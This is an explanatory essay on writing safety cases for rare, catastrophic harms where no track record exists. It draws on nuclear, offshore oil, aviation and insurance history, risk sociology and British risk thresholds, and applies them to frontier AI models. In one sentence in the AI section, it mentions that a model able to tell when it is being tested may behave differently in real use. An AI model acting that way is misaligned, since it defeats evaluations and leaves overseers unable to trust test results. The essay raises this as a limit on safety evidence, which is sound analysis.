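# Making safety cases for low-probability, high-severity harms where no track record exists

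## What a safety case is and what a missing track record takes away

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A reviewer then checks it for faults, and a board or regulator decides whether the system may go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases. Some developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) have begun to adopt the method.

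An established industry can usually base a safety case on a track record, meaning enough past operation of the same or a closely similar system to estimate how often it fails. Making the case is much harder when the harm would be catastrophic, experts think it is unlikely, and it has never happened.

### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective is the requirement a system must meet to count as safe enough. The argument is a set of claims that, if true, together imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results, calculations or expert judgement. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as the version of the system, who may use it, and for how long.

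Suppose a skating teacher wants to take twenty children onto a village pond. Her objective is that the ice will not break under them. She argues that ice 15 centimetres thick will carry the group, and that the ice is at least that thick everywhere the children will go. For the first claim she relies on the local council's table of safe thicknesses. For the second she has drilled ten holes and found between 17 and 20 centimetres of ice in each, though ten holes may miss a thin patch over a spring. Her scope is this pond, inside the ropes, with twenty children, while the air stays below freezing. If the air warms above freezing, her case no longer covers the pond, whatever she measured. Her measurements are evidence, but they would not make a safety case if she could not explain why 15 centimetres is enough.

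Whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues have the reviewer assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. They want that argument to address outcomes, so showing that the developer followed a design standard or ran the best available tests is not enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also insist that work on the case should start with the design and continue until the system goes out of service. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the argument.

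### From reactors to oil platforms

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier nuclear law. Under the Act, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear plant, and the licence conditions require a safety case. According to guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, one current condition requires an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and another requires periodic review. The licence holder still writes and owns the document. In June 2026, ONR replaced two of its guides with a single shorter one. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026) says the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents.

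The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after a disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha led to the deaths of 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator. By then, operators of onshore chemical plants had been writing similar documents, called safety reports, for almost a decade.

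*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) summarises Cullen's report as saying that a safety case should first of all assure the operators themselves, rather than the regulator, that they have been systematic and thorough. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), an account by an Australian offshore safety official, describes an example of this on a 1970s platform. While preparing its case, the operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million fixing the problem. Another operator, with safety case regulations on the way, moved its crew's living quarters onto a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge.

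These are anecdotes, and safety cases have also gone badly wrong. Haddon-Cave (2017) showed in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case for a military aircraft had produced only "paper safety". Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Such evidence is hard to get because the accidents a good case should prevent are already rare.

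### Goals instead of fixed rules

Safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, in which the law states what an operator must achieve and the operator has to argue that it has done so. The alternative is prescriptive regulation, which lists rules to follow. Wilkinson illustrates the two with British factory law from the 1960s. The Power Press Regulations 1965 were prescriptive and barred anyone from using a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory had to work out which parts were dangerous and what sort of fence they needed.

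After Piper Alpha, the North Sea moved from prescriptive regulation towards goal-setting. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the old system as one rigid set of regulations for every installation, enforced by inspection. Under the new system, operators had to identify all the hazards on their own platforms and demonstrate that they could operate safely. In practice, regimes mix the two, and Wilkinson points out in a later commentary that Cullen himself recommended both. A goal-setting regime can also produce binding rules, because once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence by running the installation any other way.

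Each style has drawbacks. Rules are usually public and clear-cut, and a regulator can enforce them consistently, but they go out of date and give a company no reason to do better than they require. A safety case gives the work to the people who know the system best, but the outcome then depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement, and Buhl and colleagues accept that an inadequate case will sometimes pass. Sujan and colleagues, who reviewed six British industries, found that the change to safety cases had sometimes confused companies and that regulators also needed training in the method.

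The choice is narrower for a new kind of system. Detailed safety rules tend to be based on past accidents, and without those, nobody knows quite which rules to write. This favours the goal-setting approach, but the lack of past accidents also leaves the regulator with little to check the operator's argument against.

### Two meanings of probability

A safety case for a rare catastrophe often contains a claim such as "the chance of this is below one in a million a year". The number can mean two different things.

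The claim that a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a harm can be read in two ways. The first treats the probability as a long-run frequency, meaning that if a very large number of such systems ran for a year, fewer than one in a million would cause the harm. A frequency is a fact about the world, and people find it out by counting. The second treats the probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a particular person expects the harm, given what they know. It shows in the odds they would accept on a bet, and it changes when they learn something. Someone can have a degree of belief about an event that will happen once or not at all, even though there is nothing to count.

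When there is a long record, reading a probability as a frequency or as a degree of belief gives nearly the same number. Someone who knows how often flights crash, and knows nothing special about tomorrow's flight, will reasonably give it about that probability of crashing. Without a record, only the degree of belief is left, so a reader needs to know whose belief it is and what it is based on.

Uncertainty has two sources. One is chance variation. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, however much they know about the die. The other is lack of knowledge. If a die may be loaded, a person might still put the chance of a six at one in six for want of a better estimate, but they don't know the real odds. A few hundred throws would remove most of that uncertainty, though the next throw would still be a matter of chance. With a catastrophe that has never happened, the uncertainty is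 mostly about the odds themselves, and there are no past cases from which to estimate them.

### What airlines can read from their record

Commercial aviation, for example, has a usable track record. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, and eight of the accidents were fatal. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

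Anyone can calculate the uncertainty in these figures. The five-year rate is based on roughly 30 fatal accidents in about 170 million flights. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a conventional 95% interval for the underlying frequency runs from about one in 4 million flights to one in 8 million. Even with this much data, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, though that is very precise by the standards of catastrophic risk.

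The same arithmetic helps to distinguish a bad year from a worsening trend. There were eight fatal accidents in 2025, more than the seven in 2024 and the five-year average of six. But at a rate of one per 5.6 million flights, 2025's traffic would produce about seven on average, and eight or more in nearly four years out of ten, so chance alone could explain the count. Deaths vary more, from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, because a few crashes account for most of them. Two crashes caused over 77% of the deaths in 2025.

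The record has flaws. IATA counts damage as major above $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted this criterion for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes milder events. The worldwide average also combines very different accident rates. In 2025, African carriers had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian carriers had 0.16, so an airline estimating its own risk has to decide which flights resemble its own.

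### What a first-of-its-kind system lacks

The skating teacher also relied on a track record, because the council's table was based on many observations of ice holding or breaking. Many modern hazards have no such table because technology creates them and there is little past experience of them. The sociologist Anthony Giddens called this manufactured risk. Anyone assessing these hazards lacks four things that airlines take for granted.

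Most obviously, a missing track record takes away a reliable estimate of the failure rate. Dividing zero failures by a short period of operation gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. Waiting for more data doesn't help much when the safety objective is strict. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. A system at that limit would cause one such event every ten million years on average, and a system a thousand times worse would cause one every ten thousand years, so we would expect a few years without an event from either.

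A track record also helps identify the ways a system can fail. The most common airline accidents of 2025 were tail strikes (the tail hits the runway), landing gear events, runway excursions and ground damage. Loss of control in flight did not occur that year, but safety staff know from past accidents to keep it on their list because it is a leading cause of deaths. Even in aviation, learning from accidents is patchy. States completed reports in line with their obligations for only 63% of the investigations that IATA reviewed from 2019 to 2023. The designers of a first-of-its-kind system have to draw up the list from analysis, analogy and imagination, and any failure they miss counts as zero in their risk estimate.

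A track record also shows whether experts are well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. An engineer who says that a part common to all airliners will fail once in a million flights will soon find out whether that's right, since at 2025 traffic it means about 39 failures a year. Suppose instead that two experts estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and one says one in a million while the other says one in a thousand. If ten years pass without it, that hardly counts against either of them, because even the second expert gave that outcome a 99% chance. Their records on other questions may help, if skill there carries over.

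Finally, there is little evidence that the safeguards work. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and those outside it had 2.55. This does not prove that the audit prevents accidents, since the airlines on the register may differ from the rest in other ways, but there were enough accidents in both groups to compare real outcomes. No such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened. Drills and tests can show that a safeguard works under the conditions people thought to try, but whether it would work in the real event remains a matter of argument.

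Anyone making or judging a safety case without a track record has to start by asking which past experience still applies. They then need to state the claim and the level of risk the system must stay under, break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and work out what failure-free tests can add. After that, they must allow for the chance that the argument itself is wrong, and word the conclusion so that boards, regulators and the public can see its limits. If the system goes ahead, it should do so in stages, so that a track record can begin to build.

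## Deciding whether past experience applies

Almost every new system resembles something older, so someone writing a safety case can usually find a record to cite. It is harder to decide whether that record is relevant to the harm people fear. In the 1980s and 1990s, several sociologists argued that for many modern technologies it is not. Historians and insurance scholars have since disputed much of this argument, but enough of it remains sound to give developers and reviewers a test they can use.

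### Why actuarial tables work for some risks

Giddens (1999), in *Risk and Responsibility*, distinguishes external risk from the manufactured risk that technology creates. External risk is the risk of events, such as illness or disablement, that strike individuals unexpectedly but happen often enough across a population to be broadly predictable. Insurers can set prices for it using actuarial tables, which list how often an event happens to people of a given age or occupation. With manufactured risk, Giddens says, people often don't know what the risks are, let alone how probable they are.

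Suppose that 1% of people aged 60 die each year, and that an insurer sells 10,000 of them a policy paying £100,000 on death. It expects about 100 deaths and £10 million in claims. In 19 years out of 20, the number of deaths will fall between roughly 80 and 120, so a premium of £1,200 per person will cover the claims in nearly every year. The insurer can set this premium without knowing who will die.

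Now suppose that the same 10,000 people live around a new kind of chemical plant, and that each year there is a 1% chance of an explosion that kills them all. The average bill is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in a year without an explosion and £1 billion in a year with one. Nobody could have found that 1% by counting past explosions, because there is only one plant and it has not exploded. *Insuring the Uninsurable*, a paper from the American insurers' trade body NAMIC, lists the conditions under which insurance works best: many independent exposures, with losses that are accidental and generally predictable. The people around the plant are not independent exposures, because the same explosion would kill them all, so for this purpose they count as a single case.

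Giddens doubts that research will turn manufactured risks into external ones over time. He argues that science and technology create as many uncertainties as they remove, and that further advances cannot resolve these uncertainties in any simple way. Scientists revise their findings, as they did when they first judged red wine harmful and later judged it beneficial in moderation, and new technologies keep appearing.

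This is too pessimistic about individual risks. In his 1998 lecture, Giddens treated as an open question whether BSE, the cattle disease then alarming Britain, would cause an outbreak among people. Time and research have largely answered it, and the human form of the disease has killed fewer than 200 people in Britain. But the government and the public had to decide about beef years before then. A safety case poses the same problem, because somebody must judge it before there is enough evidence to settle the matter.

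### Beck on insurance, blame and definition

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) made stronger claims in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his book *Risk Society*. He argued that the usual methods of calculating risk collapse for modern hazards. An ordinary accident has a place, a date and a list of victims, so an insurer can price it and pay compensation. A reactor accident may harm people born years later and far away. Beck wrote that private insurers did not and could not cover nuclear plants. He also complained that reactor safety studies estimate only quantifiable risks and leave the rest as a "residual risk" for everyone to bear.

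Twenty years later, Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, added that past experience can mislead because it leads people to prepare for the dangers they know how to calculate, and the disaster then comes from a different one. His example was the attack of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers used airliners as weapons against the United States while it was spending billions of dollars on missile defence.

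Beck's second claim was that when many parties contribute to a harm, none of them can be singled out as its cause. When farm chemicals contaminate the soil, the farmers who spread them can point to the market and to European rules that push them to overproduce. The authorities license the chemicals with the support of scientists, but neither group farms the land. "Everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause," Beck concluded. He later called this "organised irresponsibility", which Giddens explains as a situation in which people and organisations have created a risk but nobody is specifically accountable for it.

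Beck also argued that those who produce a risk strongly influence how society defines it. In the 2006 lecture he described the definition of risk as a power game, in which strong actors can minimise risks for themselves and maximise them for others. His earlier chapter gives a milder example, in which an official German council reported that the population's lead exposure was not dangerous on average. Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. The council's average could hide a group of people whose exposure was deadly. Whoever writes a safety case makes many choices of this sort, and one of the most important is which older systems to count as similar.

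### Gasworks, boilers and terrorism insurance

Beck presented all this as a break with the industrial past. Fressoz (2007), in *Beck Back in the 19th Century*, found very similar disputes in France more than a century before nuclear power. In the 1820s a company planned a 200,000-cubic-foot gasholder in Paris, ten times the size of the largest in London. Opponents said that a single malfunction put 600,000 citizens at risk, that nobody knew the true probability of an explosion, and that insurers would cover neither their houses nor the gasholder. Members of the Academy of Sciences, some of whom had invested in the technology, answered that an explosion would be disastrous for the neighbourhood but was practically impossible. The government allowed the project under strict technical requirements.

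Blame was also hard to place. After an axle broke on the Paris–Versailles railway in May 1842 and caused France's first rail disaster, the expert witnesses contradicted each other so much that the court could not establish guilt, and the victims received no compensation. In an 1855 book, the lawyer Eugène Huzar argued that scientists learn only after the event and so cannot foresee what their most powerful inventions will do. He wanted them to prove that an innovation was harmless before anyone used it. The book went through three editions in ten years.

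In *Risk and "Risk Society" in Historical Perspective*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Fressoz's article, Boudia and Jas (2007) object to the idea that risk society is radically original. They accept that large changes happen, and give nuclear weapons and reactors as an example. In the 1950s, the threat of a nuclear accident or war led people to calculate probabilities for events that had never happened or were extremely rare, which exposed the limits of thinking about risk as an insurer does. They also point out that harm can continue for decades without becoming a public issue, as it did with asbestos and tobacco. A lack of recorded harm may therefore mean only that nobody was tracking it.

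The claim about insurance is also too strong. Private insurers in the United States cover nuclear plants up to a fixed sum per site. Reactor owners share a further layer, and the law limits the total. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that insurers compensated the losses from the attacks of 2001 reasonably well, then worked with government to keep terrorism cover available in many settings. They say this contradicts much of what Beck wrote about insurability, though they found the system fragile.

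Prices from that period suggest that insurers were not calculating a probability in the usual sense. The magazine *Regulation* (2005) reports a case in which they offered only $150 million of cover, for a premium of $6.9 million a year. If that premium had matched the expected loss, the customer would have faced total destruction about once every 22 years. More likely, insurers charged heavily for their uncertainty and for the danger that one event could ruin them. A policy can therefore exist without anyone having measured the risk. Insurers can cover a risk they cannot calculate if they cap the payout, charge enough and have government backing.

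The distinction between external and manufactured risk still holds despite these criticisms, but it does not separate eras or sets of technologies. The French steam boiler began as a manufactured risk. In the early nineteenth century, boilers exploded for reasons that baffled engineers, sometimes while pressure was falling. The state then had its mining engineers register every boiler, inspect it yearly and investigate each explosion, and a central commission collected the results. This gave engineers a track record, built from explosions that killed many enginemen. Nobody can build a track record this way for a catastrophe that must not happen even once. Beck's points about blame and definition still serve as warnings to reviewers, who should ask who chose the comparison with older systems and who will answer for it if it proves wrong.

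### Four ways of not knowing

A developer who cannot apply a track record from elsewhere needs to know what kind of knowledge is missing. The British sociologist Brian Wynne distinguished risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy in a 1992 paper, *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, and restated the distinctions in a 2019 talk, *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*. Under risk, people know both the possible effects and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they may know the effects but not the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the important effects, so they cannot ask the right questions. Indeterminacy arises when the outcome depends on conditions that nobody controls, and analysts apply results from a limited setting to a wider one while forgetting the limits.

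The skating teacher from the previous section could face all four. If the council knew how often 15-centimetre ice gives way under a group, she would face a risk. If she knew that such ice sometimes breaks but not how often, she would face uncertainty. If she had never heard that a spring can thin the ice from below, she would be ignorant of a danger that ten drill holes might miss. If the ice would hold twenty children spread out but not twenty crowded round a fallen friend, the outcome would be indeterminate, because it would depend on what the children did.

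CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, show how a case can move between these categories. Regulators assessed and approved them in the 1960s. According to Wynne, the assessors did not know that the gases would rise into the stratosphere, or how they would react there under ultraviolet light. More precise tests at ground level would not have removed this ignorance. In 1974 the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, which turned the ignorance into uncertainty. British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985.

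Ignorance is a problem for a safety case because nobody can list dangers they haven't thought of. Wynne quotes an exchange at a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a government biotechnology commission asked the chair of the committee that advised on releasing genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns. The chair replied, "Which unknowns?" and said he could not respond without a clear indication of what they were. He was right that a reviewer cannot assess a danger no one has described. But, as the questioner suggested, the committee could have told ministers that its advice covered only the dangers it had considered.

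Wynne suggests that although nobody can measure ignorance, some conditions make it likely to be greater. Surprises are more probable when companies hurry to turn a young, active science into products. It is also possible to plan for surprises. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from historical case studies, begins with the need to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk, and continues with long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

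### Reliable parts and unfamiliar combinations

Engineers often know a great deal about the parts of a new system because the same valves, pumps or software libraries have been used elsewhere. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why this may not be enough. He was interested in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems have parts that can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and little chance to stop. In a system with both properties, several small faults can combine faster than people can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because he thought the design made it inevitable, even if it was rare.

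His leading example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was minor. Knowing how often the valve failed would not have shown engineers what a failure would do in combination with a misleading light and a reasonable mistake.

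Perrow's theory gives no probabilities, and it is hard to refute, since a complex system without an accident may not have had one yet. Researchers at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers and found that well-trained, watchful organisations can run hazardous systems for long periods with few serious failures. Three Mile Island had a partial precedent eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same type of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the water before they found the problem. The operators at Three Mile Island were never told about it. The record of a whole system can contain warnings that the records of its parts do not, but those warnings help only if somebody passes them on.

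Airliners are complex and tightly coupled too, yet they very rarely crash. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, tries to explain this in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems to be so rare that no affordable amount of testing could demonstrate it. Manufacturers formally meet this requirement with tests and calculations, but Downer argues that these alone cannot justify so much confidence, and that the real support comes from history. New airliners differ little from old ones, the old ones have flown an enormous number of hours, and investigators have studied their crashes in detail. He argues that nuclear reactors have similar paperwork but lack this support, because there are far fewer of them and their designs vary more.

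Past experience is a weaker guide when a new design departs from earlier ones, as the first jets did. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators traced the losses to metal fatigue in the cabin, which was pressurised on every flight. Even a familiar aircraft can be used for longer than its record covers. In 1988 a Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights, far more than most of its type, lost a large piece of its cabin roof over Hawaii, and the damage spread in a way that engineers had not expected.

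A critic could object that big changes sometimes go well. Boeing built about half of the 787 by weight from composite materials, and since 2011 the aircraft has flown without a structural disaster like the Comet's. But manufacturers had already used composites for decades in military aircraft and in smaller parts of airliners. Downer's explanation may give too little credit to testing and analysis, which help engineers decide which changes are safe to make. But Downer is right that an old system's record is believable evidence for a new one when the two differ in few ways and engineers know what those ways are.

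### A test for borrowing a record

The test has to start from a particular harm, because a system can have an excellent record of avoiding one kind of failure and no record for another. The developer should write down how the harm would happen, then identify the record it wants to use and state how much operation that record covers and whether anyone would have noticed the harm if it had happened.

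*Would the harm come about by the same mechanism?* When vaccination reached France in 1800, doctors had long experience of inoculating people with smallpox itself. Opponents objected that vaccination used cowpox, and that nobody knew its effects on the human body. Fressoz quotes one doctor, Marcus Herz, who said that even 100,000 trials could not settle the matter because the harmful effects might take years to appear. He was right that the old record did not transfer, but vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox, and many people would have died during a long delay. When a comparison like this fails, the safety case needs other evidence, but the failure does not show that the system is dangerous.

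*Will the system work in the same environment?* CFCs were harmless in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer when they reached the stratosphere. The environment includes the people around a system, so a machine that is safe with trained staff may not be safe with the public.

*Is it the same scale?* In 1823 the chemist Humphry Davy told a parliamentary inquiry into gas lighting that one could not reason with perfect confidence from small experiments to something 100,000 times larger. Scale can mean a system's physical size, the number of copies, how long it is in service or how fast it acts.

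Past experience may not apply if the system now faces a different adversary. A low rate of past attacks may reflect what attackers wanted or were able to do at the time. Before 2001, for example, most hijackers wanted to land and bargain, and airlines trained their crews accordingly. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers also study an airline's defences and change their plans in response.

If all four answers are yes, the developer can use the old failure rate. If any answer is no, the developer must show why the difference cannot matter to this harm or find separate evidence about it. The old record can still supply data on individual parts and a list of known ways to fail. Putting this burden on the developer also limits the power over definitions that worried Beck, because the developer has to defend its choice of comparison in writing and a reviewer can propose a less favorable one.

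### An airliner, a reactor and an AI model

The Boeing 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that airlines had flown for half a century. It used the same airports and faced the same weather and security threats, so most of the old record still applied. But it had larger engines in a new position, and Boeing had added software called MCAS to adjust the aircraft's handling. MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as a familiar fault and correct it quickly. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The 737's long record was good evidence about the wings and cabin but not about MCAS. A developer in this position should rely on the record for whatever is unchanged, list every change, and require new evidence about each one, including how it affects the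 crew.

Whether past experience applies to a new reactor depends on the design. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Suppose a company proposes a water-cooled reactor with a new passive cooling system and claims a rate a thousand times lower. The company is then claiming that the old record does not apply, so it cannot also cite the industry's long experience as proof of the new figure. It can still use data on pumps, pipes and operator mistakes. Less of this data applies to a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Sodium coolant runs at low pressure but burns in air, so some of the old accidents become impossible and new ones become possible. The environment has to be assessed separately for each site, since the tsunami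 at Fukushima disabled the cooling of three reactors in one common-cause failure.

Like the modified airliner, a new frontier AI model usually has a predecessor from the same developer, which may have had millions of users. The predecessor's record is evidence about everyday errors and how quickly staff notice abuse, but it is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. If the old model's record is clean because it lacked the necessary knowledge, that record gives little reassurance about a new model that has the knowledge. Boeing's engineers could list the parts they had changed. An AI developer can list its changes to the training process, but training may alter the model's behaviour in ways that nobody specified, so the list of differences that matter is incomplete.

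The other three questions are no easier. The environment changes whenever a developer lets a model run software or act on the internet without step-by-step approval. As for scale, all copies of a model share the same flaws, so a million conversations are not a million independent trials, and they may not include any serious attempt at the feared misuse. Adversaries adapt, and some will try the new model because the old one didn't help them. Unlike an airliner, a model that can tell when it is being tested may also behave differently in use.

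Some experience from outside AI still applies. Historians and police forces know something about how often groups have tried to make biological weapons and where they failed, though a capable model could change who tries and how far they get. For this kind of catastrophe, the developer can use past evidence about particular steps towards the harm, but can't get an overall failure rate from it.

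## Stating the claim and the level of risk it must stay under

A developer that cannot take a failure rate from an older system has to argue for one, and reviewers cannot check the argument unless they know exactly what it has to prove. "The risk of catastrophe is very low" is too vague to check, because one reader may take it to mean 1% and another to mean one in a million.

For example, an AI developer that wants to offer a new model to the public might claim that one year of deployment has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an event that kills 1,000 or more people. That claim is specific enough for a reviewer to dispute whether it is true and whether the limit is strict enough.

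### What a checkable claim specifies

The developer has named a harm and its size, so people could tell afterwards whether it had happened. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the claim would still hold if the model helped with several attacks that each killed 900 people, so the developer needs separate claims for smaller disasters. An event that killed ten million people would also count the same as one that killed 1,000.

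"Contributing" is the vaguest word in the claim. A model that corrects the spelling in attackers' emails has contributed in a trivial sense. The developer could count a contribution only if the model supplied or carried out a step that the event depended on. Such a step would count even if the attackers could have found the same help elsewhere.

The claim must also state its scope. Here it covers one version of the model, used by customers through the developer's own service with its safeguards running, for twelve months from release. If a thief copied the model and ran it without safeguards, the claim would not cover any resulting deaths, though the public would care about them just as much. A reviewer should ask the developer to widen the scope or make a separate case about theft.

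### How the unit changes the answer

The developer's claim limits the risk per year. A limit of one in a billion per conversation would sound much safer but could allow far more risk. If users hold a billion conversations with the model in a year, and each independently carries a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To match the yearly claim at that volume, the limit per conversation would have to be one in ten trillion.

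A limit per deployment has a different weakness, because it lets the total risk grow with the number of deployments. If a developer replaces its model every three months and allows each deployment a 1 in 10,000 chance of the harm, the total comes to about 4 in 10,000 a year, even though every deployment passes. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how the regulator makes decisions, avoids this problem for chemical plants by treating all the manufacturing and storage units that one company controls on one site as a single activity. The equivalent for AI would be one yearly limit for all the models that a developer has in use.

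The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If ten developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 1 in 100.

Some decisions need their own risk limit because they are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, people can keep using them for decades. A claim about only the first year would miss most of the period in which harm could occur, so the claim should cover everything that might follow from publication.

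### Absolute and marginal risk

The invented claim concerns absolute risk, because it counts every qualifying event the model contributes to. Marginal risk is only the risk the model adds. Suppose a different model has a 15 in 100,000 chance of contributing to such an event in a year, but in two-thirds of those cases the attackers would have succeeded with other tools. Its marginal risk is 5 in 100,000, which is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, although its absolute risk is above that limit.

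A good argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model saves nobody if it gives attackers nothing they don't already have. But the baseline can move. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 4 in 100,000 to the yearly risk compared with what was already on sale. Each stays under a marginal limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they add twice that much. If the developers had all measured from the risk before the first release, the third model would have exceeded the limit.

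*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that standards could weaken across the industry as a result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a fixed baseline for one of its tests, which measures how much a model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021. A developer that makes a claim about marginal risk should fix the date of its baseline in this way and also report the absolute risk.

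### How other industries set their limits

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It normally rules out risks in the top region whatever their benefits, and it seldom asks for further action on those in the bottom region, which it calls broadly acceptable. The middle region contains risks that people tolerate for their benefits, provided the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

The upper boundary for an individual's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE concedes that the upper limits rarely have any effect in practice. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work.

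The invented developer's 1 in 10,000 is the same number as HSE's limit for the public, but the developer's figure is the chance of an event, while HSE's is the chance that a particular person dies. In a country of 60 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills 1,000 of them at random adds about 1 in 600 million to each person's risk. That is a trivial risk to each individual, even though the event would be a national disaster.

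Regulators therefore use a second kind of limit for accidents that kill many people at once. They draw an FN-curve, which plots the number of deaths, N, against how often accidents kill at least that many. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

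HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended this single point into a line. On that line, the highest tolerable frequency for N or more deaths is:

1/5,000 × 50/N per year

For 1,000 deaths this gives 1 in 100,000 a year, so the invented developer's limit is ten times too loose. A steeper line, on which ten times the deaths requires a hundredth of the frequency, would give 1 in 2 million. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit is stricter still, at 1 in 10 million. The developer therefore cannot say that its limit follows industrial practice, and must either tighten it or explain what benefit justifies a looser one.

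Britain has enforced its limit on the risk of multiple deaths loosely. A later official estimate put about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites above it, and under the inspectors' guidance, policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in risks of this kind alone. HSE is stricter about proposed housing near a chemical plant than about existing housing, because refusing permission costs much less than changing what is already there. For the same reason, a regulator could set a lower limit for an unreleased AI model than for one on which many businesses already depend.

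Operators whose risks fall in the tolerable region must still reduce them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This duty requires them to ask what more they could do and why they have not done it. They can reject a reasonable measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The HSE guidance mentioned a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 to 1 for the highest tolerable risks, and valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008.

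This test can require surprisingly little spending from a company when the catastrophe it fears is rare. Suppose the invented developer's risk were exactly at its limit, the event would kill exactly 1,000 people, and a new safeguard would halve the chance of it. The safeguard would save an average of 0.05 lives a year, worth £82,500. Even at a ratio of 10, the developer could refuse to spend more than £825,000 a year on it, a small sum for a large AI company. If the event would kill a million people, that figure rises to £825 million. The result depends heavily on how many deaths the developer assumes for the "or more" in its claim.

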